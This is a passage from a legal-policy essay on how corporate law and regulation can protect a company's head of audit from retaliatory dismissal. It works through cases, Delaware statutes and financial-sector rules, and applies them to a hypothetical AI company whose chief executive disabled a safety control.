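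McQuade remained treasurer for nine years, until the board replaced him on 2 May 1928. Stoneham had chosen four of the seven directors and controlled them completely. Those four voted for a new treasurer, McQuade voted for himself, and Stoneham and McGraw abstained. The trial judge found that McQuade had done nothing wrong. According to the judge's findings, McQuade had antagonised Stoneham by repeatedly challenging his power over the company's money, and Stoneham had removed him for protecting the company and its minority stockholders.

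The lower courts refused to put McQuade back in office but awarded him his lost salary of $10,000 a year. New York's highest court reversed that award. In *McQuade v Stoneham*, Chief Judge Pound (1934) assumed that Stoneham had acted merely to get rid of McQuade and accepted that Stoneham had treated him shabbily. But he held that directors must use their own judgment about who should hold office, so a contract that made them liable for changing officers was void. He wrote that directors' "motives may not be questioned so long as their acts are legal". Stoneham and McGraw owed their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to McQuade.

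Pound's second reason for ruling against McQuade was that McQuade had been a city magistrate throughout his time as treasurer, and state law barred magistrates from any other business. Judge Irving Lehman agreed with this reason but rejected the first. He pointed out that the agreement had given minority stockholders a protection they would otherwise have lacked, and that Stoneham broke it because he found that protection irksome. Lehman wrote that the directors' freedom to choose officers was "a fiction rather than a fact". This seems a more accurate description of the Giants' board, since four of its seven directors did what Stoneham wanted. Voiding the agreement to protect the board's independence therefore mainly freed Stoneham from his obligations under it.

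The same court narrowed the decision two years later. David Clark owned a quarter of two small medicine companies, and John Dodge owned the rest. Dodge had promised to keep Clark as general manager of one of them while he was "faithful, efficient and competent". In *Clark v Dodge* (Crouch, 1936), the court held that Clark could sue to enforce the promise, because every stockholder had agreed to it and it harmed nobody. The court limited the broad statements in McQuade's case to the facts of that case. Dodge's promise was effectively a for-cause rule, so such a rule for an officer isn't inherently unlawful. A company with hundreds of investors could not easily get them all to sign such an agreement, and would have to consider other devices, such as a term in its charter.

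### Why a contract can secure pay but not the office

McQuade's contract was with other stockholders, whereas a head of audit would normally have one with the company. A contract with the company gives her more protection, but it still does not secure her job.

The statutes treat an officer's position separately from her employment contract. In New York, a board can dismiss an officer without cause, but she keeps her contract rights, and California's rule is similar. The New York Appellate Division applied this distinction in *Rochester v. Bergen* (1943), which concerned two men with ten-year employment contracts. The court refused to read the contracts as a promise to keep the men as president and treasurer for that time, because directors may not "fetter in advance" their choice of officers. The state's highest court had taken the same view in *Fells v. Katz* (1931), where it would not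 regulate directors' reasonable decisions about dismissal, even if those decisions left the company liable for unlawful discharge.

The law preserves this power because directors have a continuing duty to judge who is fit for each office. If an earlier board could guarantee someone's post, the current board could not act on what it has learned since. The guarantee can still bind the company as an employer, in which case the company owes damages if it breaks its promise. Courts are also reluctant to force people to keep working together when one side wants to stop.

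Suppose the head of audit has a three-year contract at $500,000 a year that allows dismissal only for misconduct. If the directors dismiss her after one year for no good reason, she can claim up to $1 million, less what she earns or could reasonably have earned elsewhere. A large AI company can easily afford that, so the contract may not deter the directors from dismissing her. But she may be less afraid to report something that could get her dismissed if she knows she will be paid for the remaining two years.

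### Officer or employee

All of this assumes that the head of audit is an officer. In Delaware, a company's officers are the people given that status by its bylaws or a board resolution. The statute requires no particular titles, and *Delaware does and doesn't define officer* points out that a company could call its most senior officer whatever it likes. California does require certain officers, which Counsel Stack's *California § 312* lists as a chair or president, a secretary and a chief financial officer. Any others exist only if the bylaws or the board create them. Neither state requires a company to have an officer in charge of audit, and the title "chief audit executive" does not by itself make someone an officer.

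If neither the bylaws nor the board has ever mentioned the overseer's post, she is probably an ordinary employee. The board delegates the authority to hire and dismiss staff to the chief executive, and most American employees work at will. He can then dismiss her himself unless a contract, a company rule or a statute prevents it.

Even if an overseer is an officer, who can dismiss her may depend on who appointed her. Westech's bylaws let the chairman or the president dismiss any officer he had appointed, with or without cause, unless the board provided otherwise. Many California companies have similar bylaws for subordinate officers, according to *Hiring & Firing Officers In California*. Under such bylaws, a chief executive who creates an audit office and appoints someone to it may be able to dismiss her as easily as if she were not an officer.

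To protect the officer from the chief executive, the board should elect her itself and state in the bylaws that only the board can dismiss her. She can then enforce that rule in court. Gorman sued under section 225 of Delaware's statute, which also lets an officer whose title to the office is disputed ask the Court of Chancery whether her removal was valid. If the chief executive had no authority to dismiss her, an email from him dismissing her would not end her term. She would stay in office until the directors voted to remove her. They might do so the next day, but they would have to take responsibility for the decision.

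### When a dismissal breaches the directors' duties

Directors are fiduciaries, so they must use their powers for the benefit of the company and its stockholders. Even where a statute lets them dismiss an auditor without cause, they may breach their duty of loyalty if they dismiss her to hide their own misconduct or to protect a chief executive to whom they are beholden.

Directors may also breach their duty to monitor the company. In *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors for referrals, Delaware's Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and treated it as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach that duty if they make no attempt to create such a system,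 or create one and then consciously ignore the information it provides.

Allen warned that stockholders would rarely win such a case, and for two decades they rarely got to trial. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more serious. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak that investigators traced to Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. A stockholder alleged that managers had known of positive tests for listeria, but that the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Chief Justice Leo Strine reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it.

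Model safety could plausibly be as central to an AI company. But most of these cases involve a breach of the law, and Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging business risks. If only the voluntary White House accord required the control that the chief executive disabled, the directors would argue that they had no legal violation to monitor. A stockholder would have a stronger case if a statute or a binding contract had also required the control.

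The dismissal itself could be unusually good evidence that the directors knew about a problem, which stockholders in these cases usually struggle to show. The directors cannot easily claim ignorance if the minutes record that the head of audit showed them the logs and emails on Monday and that they dismissed her on Tuesday without further inquiry. They could still claim that they had lost confidence in her for other reasons, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them. But if the chief executive persuades them to dismiss her before she reports, they may be able to say truthfully that they never saw the finding.

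The head of audit cannot sue for this breach on her own behalf, because the directors' duty is to the company and its stockholders. The company could sue, but the directors normally control that decision. This leaves a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. In Delaware, the stockholder faces several obstacles:

- He must have owned shares when the directors acted.
- He must first ask the board to sue, or allege specific facts showing that at least half of its members could not consider the request impartially.
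- He must show that the directors acted in bad faith or out of disloyalty. Most charters exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.
- To recover money, he must show that the breach harmed the company. If the unsafe release led to no accident, fine or lost business, there may be little to recover.

Stockholders can inspect some company records before they sue, and board minutes are among the most useful. They might also have a claim against the chief executive, since the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight.

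A successful derivative suit would not give the head of audit her job back. Any damages go to the company, even if she owns shares and brings the suit herself. A court could in principle set aside a disloyal vote, but it would have little reason to force directors to keep an officer whom a properly motivated board could dismiss a week later. Judge Reyes faced the same difficulty with the inspectors general in 2025. Pound made a related point about McQuade, who was suing for himself while the minority stockholders he had tried to protect were not complaining. The head of audit's personal claims must come from her contract or a statute that protects whistleblowers.

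Fiduciary duty is therefore more useful to the officer before the board votes on her dismissal than afterwards. An independent director who could be sued over the decision has a personal reason to ask what she found and to insist that the minutes record the answer.

### How the board's power differs from the President's

A President and a board can both dismiss most of their senior subordinates at will. The President's power comes from the Constitution, as the Supreme Court read it in *Slaughter*, while a board's comes from ordinary state statutes. Where the President's power applies, only a constitutional amendment or a later Supreme Court decision could remove it. A state legislature, however, could bar companies from dismissing their heads of audit without cause, and directors would have no grounds to object under Article II.

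Legislatures do revise these statutes. Delaware's expressly authorised either directors or stockholders to elect officers until a 1967 revision dropped the wording. As Noble noted, commentators still disagree about whether that change took the power from stockholders. In Delaware and California, companies can also change the rule for themselves. An AI company that wants to protect its head of audit therefore has options that Congress has lost for many federal officials, although the company's directors may not want to use them.

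The two powers also differ in how many people must agree. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that several delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a council instead of a single President, "but unity won out" (quoted in Lucas and O'Neil, 2026, *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*). A corporate board is such a council and has to vote to dismiss an officer, whereas one person can dismiss a federal official by email.

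Under Delaware's default rules, a minority of the board can dismiss an officer. A majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss an officer. The bylaws can reduce the quorum to a third, which would let three directors meet and two decide. They can also require more votes than the default. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a single director who objects can normally force the others to meet. That gives the head of audit a chance to have someone raise her findings before the vote.

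This advantage disappears if one person controls the board, as Stoneham did the Giants' board. Delaware allows a board with a single member. On larger boards, a controlling stockholder can often replace directors who disagree with him, as the President now can on most commissions.

The last difference concerns duties. The President must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, but a voter cannot sue him on the government's behalf for dismissing an official disloyally, as stockholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for dismissing an officer disloyally. This affects how well the argument in *Slaughter*, that nobody can answer for subordinates he cannot dismiss, applies to companies. Directors must also answer for failing to monitor the company, and an auditor whom the chief executive cannot intimidate helps them monitor it. This gives directors a legal reason, which a President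 does not have, to accept some limits on dismissing the auditor.

### Removal for cause in the old law of corporations

Corporate officers were not always removable at will. In seventeenth-century England, many towns were corporations chartered by the Crown, and disputes about their officers produced much of the early law on dismissal. *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) traces how that law developed. Judges treated a town office much like property because it could carry a share in the town's lands and goods, or be tied to its holder's trade.

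In *Bagg's Case* (1615), Chief Justice Edward Coke held that a town could remove an officer only if a court had convicted him or its charter gave it a power of removal. James Bagg, a leading townsman of Plymouth, had insulted the mayor. According to the headnote, words of contempt, even against the town's chief officer, were not good grounds for removal. Writers sometimes cite the case for a less strict rule, that a corporation may remove an officer only for cause and after a hearing.

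Judges relaxed the rule over the next century and a half. By 1728 they accepted that every corporation had some power to remove its officers, and in 1758 Lord Mansfield confirmed that a corporation could remove them for cause even if its charter did not expressly grant that power. The officer had to receive notice of the charge and a proper chance to defend himself. The cause also had to be serious. Bankruptcy was not enough, and neither was a four-month absence or a single deliberate neglect of duty that harmed nobody.

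The most relevant of these decisions for an overseer concerned an officer of the town of Wells in 1767, who had disobeyed the mayor and given advice that turned out to be wrong. Mansfield refused to treat this as a breach of duty, because the officer had acted on a sincere opinion and owed his duty to the town, not the mayor. By the same reasoning, a head of audit would owe her duty to the company, and defying the chief executive or making an honest mistake would not be grounds for dismissing her.

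Courts still use these decisions, though mostly for public officials. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held that judges may review the President's reasons for dismissing Lisa Cook, quoting an 1893 Minnesota decision that traced such review back to *Bagg's Case*. Business corporations, however, now operate under statutes that let a board dismiss officers without cause.

The old cases are a weak argument for bringing the rule back. A town was not a business with investors, and during the Revolution Americans rejected the idea that an office is its holder's property. The cases do show that removal at will is not essential to a corporation. English law on appointed public officials is a closer model for reform, because it started from removal at will and Parliament then limited that power.

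Simon Harcourt became clerk of the peace for Middlesex in 1689, under a recent statute that let him keep the post as long as he behaved well in it. The official who had appointed him soon lost his own position, and in 1692 that official's successor, the Earl of Bedford, gave the clerkship to his own steward, John Fox. Harcourt sued Fox for the money Fox had collected as clerk. Chief Justice John Holt acknowledged that the Earl had good reasons to want his own clerk, since the clerk's mistakes would embarrass him. But Parliament had taken the power of removal from the person who appointed the clerk and given it to the county's justices of the peace as a group, who could use it only for misbehaviour. Holt thought the purpose was to put the clerk "out of fear" of losing his office for anything else.

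## Giving the dismissal decision to someone other than the board

A company can move the power to dismiss its head of audit to someone she is less likely to offend, as Parliament did for the clerk of the peace. It does not need a new statute, because Delaware law already allows several private arrangements for doing this. They differ most in who can undo them.

| Device | Who creates it | Whom it stops | Who can undo it |
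|---|---|---|---|
| Sole authority for the audit committee | The board | The chief executive | A majority of the board |
| Supermajority bylaw | The stockholders, or the board if the charter lets it amend bylaws | A bare majority of directors | Anyone who can amend the bylaws |
| Charter provision | The founders, or later the board and stockholders together | The board | The board and stockholders together, and sometimes a protected class of stock |
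| Stockholder agreement | The board and one or more stockholders | The board | The same parties |
| Board seat for the overseer | The stockholders | The other directors, but only as to the seat | The stockholders |
| Employment by a parent nonprofit or trust | The parent or trust | The company's board and chief executive | The parent or trust |
| Limited liability company agreement | The company's members | Anyone the agreement restricts | Anyone the agreement allows to amend it |

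The rules for the first five come from the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*.

### Sole authority for the audit committee

Under section 141(c), a board can create a committee of one or more directors and give it almost any of the board's powers. The board could therefore resolve that only the audit committee may dismiss the head of audit. The chief executive could no longer dismiss her himself, and if every committee member is independent, no director who works for him would have a vote.

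A majority of the directors can take this authority back by passing a new resolution, or by replacing committee members who refuse to dismiss the auditor. If the committee's authority is in the bylaws, the directors have to amend those first, but many charters let them do so alone. The committee can't protect its authority by amending the bylaws itself, because section 141(c) bars committees from doing so. Still, directors who override their audit committee to dismiss an auditor create a record that a stockholder could later use against them.

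If the committee has three members, two are normally enough to dismiss the auditor. The Delaware Code lets the board reduce the quorum to a third, and one member could then meet alone and dismiss her. A board that wants to protect its auditor should instead require every member's vote for dismissal.

### Nine directors, five of them loyal

Suppose the AI company in the example has nine directors, who all attend its meetings, and five of them vote as the chief executive wishes. He wants to dismiss the head of audit before she finishes her report on the disabled safety control. Under a majority rule, his five votes are enough. A two-thirds rule requires six, so he has to win over one of the other four directors. Under a seven-of-nine rule, he has to win over two.

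If the rule is in a bylaw, he may not have to persuade anyone. Stockholders can always amend a Delaware company's bylaws, and section 109 of the Delaware Code lets the charter give directors the same power. If the directors can amend the bylaws by majority vote, the five can repeal the two-thirds rule and dismiss her at the same meeting. The bylaw could require six votes for its own repeal, which section 141(b) seems to allow because it lets bylaws raise the number of votes needed for the board to act. However, a controlling stockholder could still repeal the bylaw.

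A supermajority rule in the charter is much harder to remove. Under section 242(b)(4), a company can repeal it only by the same supermajority, so six directors would have to support the change before the stockholders voted on it.

The chief executive could also exploit the rule's wording. If it requires two-thirds of the directors present, rather than of the whole board, his five votes are enough whenever fewer than three of the other four attend. He might also enlarge the board, because the bylaws usually fix its size and the directors can normally fill new seats themselves. Three more loyal directors would give him eight votes out of twelve, exactly two-thirds. If the rule requires seven votes whatever the size of the board, he would need only two more loyal directors. If it requires seven-ninths of the board, he would need nine more, for fourteen votes out of eighteen.

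### A consent right in the charter

Section 141(a) lets a charter take a decision away from the directors or make it depend on someone else. Section 102(d) lets most charter provisions depend on a decision by "any person or body", including one outside the company. The charter in the example might provide that the company cannot dismiss its head of audit without the written consent of an independent trust, even if all nine directors vote to dismiss her.

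The chief executive's allies would have to repeal the consent right first, which normally takes a majority of the directors and a majority of the outstanding stock. That is a serious obstacle at a company with many independent investors, but not at one where the chief executive holds most of the votes.

The founders can close this gap by giving the trust its own class of stock and attaching the consent right to that class. Under section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code, an amendment that adversely changes a class's powers or special rights needs that class's separate approval, so the trust could block an amendment that repealed its consent right. This works only if the right belongs to the trust's shares. In a 2024 Delaware case, holders of non-voting stock claimed they were entitled to a separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. They lost because the right to sue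 an officer belongs to stockholders generally and is not a special right of one class.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, discussed the limits of such provisions in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024). A charter often lets directors issue new preferred stock on terms they choose, but he thought they could not use this power to bind the board, which would take a charter provision addressed to the board. He noted that a merger can also rewrite a charter, so the trust would need a carefully drafted right to vote on mergers. Even a charter cannot override the mandatory parts of the statute, and another judge had suggested that some limits on a board's role in mergers and charter amendments might be invalid even in a charter. A veto over dismissing one officer interferes much less with the board's role than those limits do, but Laster left open whether a charter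 could give control over officers to an outside party to a contract.

Delaware also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. If one of the four independent directors had two votes on dismissing the head of audit, the chief executive's side would have five votes out of ten. That is not a majority, so the motion would fail. This would not require an outsider, but the company would have to choose that director carefully.

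### The Moelis agreement

Founders and investors who want vetoes often put them in a contract with the company instead of in its charter. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, the day before it sold shares to the public in 2014. According to *Court Overrules Stockholder Agreement* (Today's General Counsel, 2024), the company needed his consent for 18 kinds of action, including removing the chief executive and certain other officers. The directors therefore could not dismiss him unless he agreed.

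Moelis & Company's founder hardly needed the agreement at first. He held 96.8 per cent of the votes at the time and could have replaced the directors, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). Such a contract becomes more valuable as a founder sells shares, because it can preserve his control after he loses his majority.

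A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, bought shares in Moelis & Co in November 2014 and sued the company in March 2023. In February 2024 Laster held that the consent rights and some terms about who would sit on the board were invalid under section 141(a). The company could have limited its directors' power in its charter but had used a contract instead. McCarter & English's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* notes that a separate term violated section 141(c), the provision on committees.

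Laster did not hold that every contract restricting a board is invalid. A lender may, for example, require a company to borrow no more money as an ordinary part of a commercial bargain. But he treated the Moelis contract as an agreement about who governs the company. For such agreements, Delaware judges ask whether a term removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment on management matters.

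The ruling alarmed corporate lawyers because many companies had similar contracts. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that the decision cast doubt on thousands of these contracts.

### A father's veto over his son's dismissal

Laster's second decision on these agreements, *Wagner* in May 2024, dealt directly with officers. Lowry Baldwin had founded an insurance business with his son Trevor and two partners, and it went public as BRP Group in October 2019. Under an agreement made at the time, BRP needed Lowry's written approval to hire, dismiss or replace its chief executive, its chief financial officer or "any other senior management or key employee". The requirement also covered their pay and any other significant decision about them, and would last as long as his group owned at least 10 per cent of the stock. By the time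 Ruby Wagner, a stockholder, sued in 2023, sales had reduced the group's share of the votes from about 70 per cent to 23.

Trevor was the chief executive, so the directors could not replace him unless his father, Lowry, agreed. Laster held that this restriction violated section 141(a). It also violated section 142, on officers, because nothing in BRP's charter or bylaws gave Lowry that power.

The wording was broad enough to cover a head of audit, and anyone drafting a consent right for one could learn from it, because a veto over dismissal alone would let the directors cut her pay or make other decisions that drive her out. But Lowry's veto also shows why it matters who holds the right. If BRP's head of audit had reported misconduct by Trevor, her protection from dismissal would have depended on Lowry, who was Trevor's father and could also block Trevor's dismissal.

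After Wagner sued, Lowry agreed to approve any action that BRP's eight independent directors, meeting with all present, unanimously found in good faith to be in the company's interest. Any one of them could therefore keep Lowry's veto in place. Laster accepted this as a procedural limit that satisfied section 141(a), though it did not cure the problem under section 142. His reasoning gives some support to a rule requiring every independent director to approve the dismissal of a head of audit, provided the rule is in the bylaws or the charter.

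### What section 122(18) allows

Delaware's legislature changed the law without waiting for the appeal in the Moelis case. The governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) on 17 July, and its new section 122(18) took effect on 1 August. Despite section 141(a), a company may now promise current or prospective stockholders that it will not take a listed action, or will take it only with someone's consent. It may also promise that its directors will act in a particular way.

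The listed actions can include dismissing an officer, so an AI company could agree with an investor not to dismiss its head of audit without the investor's consent. The other stockholders would not get a vote on the agreement, and the directors would set the minimum the investor must give in return, which might be just buying shares.

The other party to the contract must be a stockholder, or someone about to become one, and must be acting in that capacity, so a trust with no shares could not sign. The trust could apparently hold the consent right under an investor's contract, because the section allows "persons or bodies", not only stockholders, to hold such rights. The head of audit probably could not use the section to protect herself, even if she owned shares, since she would be bargaining as an employee. Under section 122(5), a contract that authorises an officer to act for the company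 remains subject to section 141(a).

Lawyers disagree about how much the new section changed. A court cannot enforce a term against the company if the term conflicts with the charter or would be illegal in a charter. The board's ordinary power to take the action does not count as a conflict. Hogan Lovells' *Wagner v. BRP* (2024) concludes that the section overrules both of Laster's decisions for later lawsuits. Laster ruled on a third agreement in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024), and wrote that the section could change the outcome for only some of that agreement's provisions. Hogan Lovells' reading seems better for a veto over officers. Such a veto would probably be lawful in a charter, because Delaware lets a charter contain anything that a bylaw may contain, including rules on how officers are chosen.

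If the company dismisses the overseer without the investor's consent, the investor can sue for any remedy the law governing the contract provides, which may include a court order. The overseer herself may have no right to sue. The investor and the board can also cancel the agreement without asking her, perhaps as part of the next round of investment.

### The criticism of the amendment

*Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, calls the 2024 amendments "significant & controversial". Dozens of law professors opposed the bill before it passed. The main objection was that a founder would no longer need stockholders' consent to gain a veto after investors had bought in. This used to require a charter amendment, on which stockholders voted, but directors can now grant the veto by contract and bind later directors to it. Critics also thought the legislature should have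 let the Supreme Court rule first.

Supporters could answer that investors had relied on such contracts for years, and that a founder or fund may refuse to invest without one. That is a good reason to protect existing agreements, but a weaker one for letting a board give away any of its powers in future without a vote. The objection matters for auditors too, because a board that can quietly give an independent trust a veto over an auditor's dismissal can also give the chief executive's friends a veto over the chief executive's dismissal.

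### The outcome on appeal

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision in the Moelis case without deciding whether the agreement had been valid. The pension fund lost because of laches, a rule that bars a claim after an unreasonable delay (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The ruling also spared the company a $6 million legal bill.

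The result depended on whether the agreement was void or voidable. Delay does not bar a challenge to a void act, so Laster had refused to apply laches. The Supreme Court asked in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* whether the company could have achieved the same thing by any lawful means, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026). It could have put the vetoes in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable and the fund had to challenge it promptly. The justices rejected the fund's argument that the agreement violated the statute anew each day it was in force. They also did not rule on the substance of section 122(18), as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out.

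Wagner then conceded that she had also sued too late, and on 7 May the Delaware Supreme Court reversed her victory in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026). She had sued a little more than three years after BRP signed its agreement, though only about two years after she bought her shares. Delaware courts usually use a three-year guide, counted from the signing. An agreement that protects a head of audit would therefore become much harder to challenge after about three years, even for investors who buy shares later. A stockholder might still be able to challenge a particular use of the veto, but Wagner could not because she had not alleged that Lowry ever used his.

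### Which fiduciary duties remain

Section 122(18) sets aside section 141(a) but leaves the directors' fiduciary duties in place. Directors who grant a veto to keep a favoured chief executive in office can still breach their duty of loyalty by signing the agreement.

Once directors have validly signed a contract, their fiduciary duties will not release them from it. In *Wagner*, Laster reviewed four decades of cases and found that directors have no "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts". In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could not abandon a merger agreement merely because a better offer might come along. Some of the court's language in a 1994 case pointed the other way, but in 2014 it confirmed that a court should not strip an innocent party of its contract rights. A party generally loses those rights only if it knowingly helped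 the directors breach their duties. If the directors honestly conclude that their head of audit is incompetent, they still need the consent they promised to obtain. They could break the contract and pay damages, but the veto holder could ask a court to enforce the contract.

The holder owes much less to the company than the directors do. Contract law requires good faith, so Laster thought the company might win if Lowry withheld approval out of spite or to extract an unrelated benefit. But Lowry could lawfully have kept Trevor in his job if he sincerely thought Trevor was the best person for it.

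A veto holder may also owe fiduciary duties if it is a controlling stockholder. Delaware's 2025 amendments define that term narrowly for the rules on conflicts of interest, and the state's Supreme Court upheld them in February 2026 (Montgomery 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). A controlling stockholder must have a majority of the votes, a right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power equivalent to majority control. A trust that holds one special share and a veto over a single dismissal has none of these. Its trustees will have duties under the trust's terms, but they probably owe the company's other stockholders little beyond good faith. The trust could then protect an auditor from directors who have something to hide, but it could also keep a bad auditor in place against the wishes of honest directors.

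### A seat on the board for the overseer

Directors cannot remove one another. Section 141(k) gives that power to the stockholders, and if one class of stock elected a director, only that class can remove her without cause. A trust could therefore elect the head of audit to the board through its own class of stock, and the chief executive's five allies could not remove her.

They could still dismiss her as head of audit and leave her on the board. She would lose her staff and budget but keep her vote, her place at meetings and a director's right to inspect the company's records. That would make it much harder to bury her findings. But the protection would last only for her term as a director, which is at most three years on a staggered board. A court held in 2000 that a charter cannot give a director permanent tenure.

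As a director, however, the auditor would share responsibility for decisions she is supposed to examine. If the board approves a model's release and she later audits that release, she is partly checking her own work. She could abstain, but at an AI company she might have to abstain from many of the board's most important votes. The trust could avoid the problem by electing an independent director to chair the audit committee and leaving the auditor off the board.

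### An employer outside the company

A board also cannot dismiss someone the company does not employ. A parent nonprofit or trust could hire the head of audit and lend her to the company under a contract that guarantees her access to its staff and records. Some AI companies already have a suitable body, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

The company's directors could respond by cancelling the contract or cutting off her access. A parent with a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors, but a trust without that power would have to go to court. She would keep her salary in the meantime, but might go months without seeing any files.

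If the company's nonprofit parent decides whether to dismiss the overseer, her job depends on the people who run the parent. If the same people sit on both boards, she gains little protection. A protection in the parent's charter may also be easier to repeal than one in the company's. A Delaware nonprofit has no stockholders, and under section 242(b)(3) a majority of its governing body can normally amend its charter without anyone else's agreement. The nonprofit can prevent this by requiring outside approval for amendments in its charter.

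### A limited liability company agreement

An AI business could also operate as a limited liability company (LLC), which has members instead of stockholders and need not have a board. Delaware lets the members arrange almost everything by agreement. They could allow dismissal of the head of audit only for misconduct, give her the right to enforce that rule even though she is not a member, and require an outsider's approval for any amendment, a combination that no Delaware corporation can achieve as simply.

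The same freedom can weaken other safeguards, because an LLC agreement may eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties, though not the basic contractual duty of good faith. An auditor might then have a secure job but report to managers who face little legal risk if they ignore her.

A company can combine the two forms. BRP, for example, is a listed corporation that runs its whole business through an LLC. An AI company with that structure could put the auditor's protection in the LLC's agreement and sell ordinary shares in the corporation above it. But the corporation's directors would control the LLC, so the protection would bind them only if they needed someone else's consent to change the agreement.

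### Which principal to choose

These devices make the head of audit less dependent on one principal and more dependent on another. Whether that helps her depends on whose conduct she is examining. An independent audit committee can protect her when she reports on the chief executive, but not when the committee approved disabling the control. A trust's veto can protect her from both the chief executive and the committee, unless the chief executive chooses the trustees or her findings concern the trust.

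The trustees also have to know enough to use their power well. If they meet twice a year and hear only from the board, they will probably accept its reasons for dismissing the overseer. The charter could require them to read her findings and hear from her before they decide.

The trust could either share the power to dismiss the auditor with the board or hold it alone. If both must agree, the auditor can offend either one and keep her job. This protects her well against retaliation, but it also lets an auditor who has stopped looking for problems stay as long as the board is happy with her. If the trust alone decides, it can remove an auditor who has grown too close to management, but she is no longer protected from the trust. The Postal Service's inspector general has the first kind of protection, since the agency's governors and outside commissioners must both agree to remove her.

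For an AI company, retaliation by the chief executive or the board seems the greater danger when an auditor has found a serious breach of a safety promise, and collusion when she has reported nothing for years. A company could address both by requiring the trust's consent to dismiss her during a fixed term and letting the trust alone decide whether to reappoint her.

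## Laws that forbid dismissal or require outside consent

Private arrangements like these depend on a company wanting to protect its overseer, and the people who set one up can usually agree to end it. Some legislatures and regulators have therefore required private employers to protect their overseers. The weakest of these laws only stop management from dismissing an overseer without the board's approval. Stronger ones limit the grounds on which anyone in the company may dismiss her, and a few also require an outsider's consent.

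### Compliance officers at investment funds

A mutual fund usually has no staff, so a separate company, the investment adviser, manages its money for a fee. The fund's directors supervise the adviser on behalf of investors. At the end of 2003 the SEC adopted Rule 38a-1, which requires each fund to appoint a chief compliance officer to run its procedures for obeying securities law. This officer often works for the adviser, and much of the job is examining the adviser's conduct.

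Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 270.38a–1* (2016), a fund may remove its chief compliance officer only if its board approves, including a majority of the directors who are not "interested persons", which roughly means those without ties to the adviser. Suppose a fund has eight directors, six of them independent. If both insiders and three of the independent directors vote to remove her, they have a majority of the board but only half of the independent directors, so she stays. The same two majorities must approve her pay, a decision the IIA's standards leave largely to management.

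According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, she must also meet separately with the independent directors at least once a year. Another clause forbids the adviser's staff and the fund's officers and directors from coercing or misleading her. The directors cannot repeal the rule because it is a federal regulation, whereas they could repeal an internal audit charter.

The directors still need no particular reason to remove her. The rule also protects only her "responsibilities" at the fund, so an adviser that employs her may be able to end her employment and leave her in the post without a salary. The protection is weaker at unit investment trusts, which hold a fixed portfolio and have no board. There, approval comes from either the principal underwriter, which sells the trust, or the depositor, which sets it up.

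A similar SEC rule covers firms that deal in security-based swaps, which are derivatives linked to particular shares or loans. It requires a majority of the board to approve the compliance chief's pay and removal but gives the independent directors no separate vote, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A chief executive who controls five of nine directors could therefore remove the compliance chief.

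### Heads of audit at banks

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has protected heads of audit at large banks since 2014 through guidelines called "heightened standards". Under these guidelines, the board's audit committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief audit executive. The chief executive may still oversee the audit executive's administrative work, but the heads of the bank's business units may not. The arrangement resembles the IIA's, except that if a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem and then enforce the plan.

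These guidelines have applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) projected that this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026) describes the proposal as letting most large institutions choose the risk framework that suits them best. The 30 banks no longer covered could keep their audit committees' control over dismissal, but that control would then rest on each bank's own documents, which its directors can rewrite.

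The European Union, by contrast, has widened its protection against removal. Article 76 of its Capital Requirements Directive used to protect only a bank's head of risk management, who could not be removed from the post without the prior approval of the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors when they act as supervisors of management. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) extended the protection to the heads of all "internal control functions". The amended definitions, which Lawplayer reproduces, include internal audit and compliance as well as risk management. Member states had to apply most of the new rules from 11 January 2026.

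The European version deals better with a chief executive who has a vote on the board. German companies, for example, have a separate supervisory board on which no current executive may sit, so a German bank's chief executive cannot vote on dismissing the head of audit. The supervisory board can still dismiss the head of audit for its own reasons, since Article 76 does not list permitted grounds. All these financial rules fail when the directors themselves want to stop the overseer's work.

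### A ban on dismissal for doing the job

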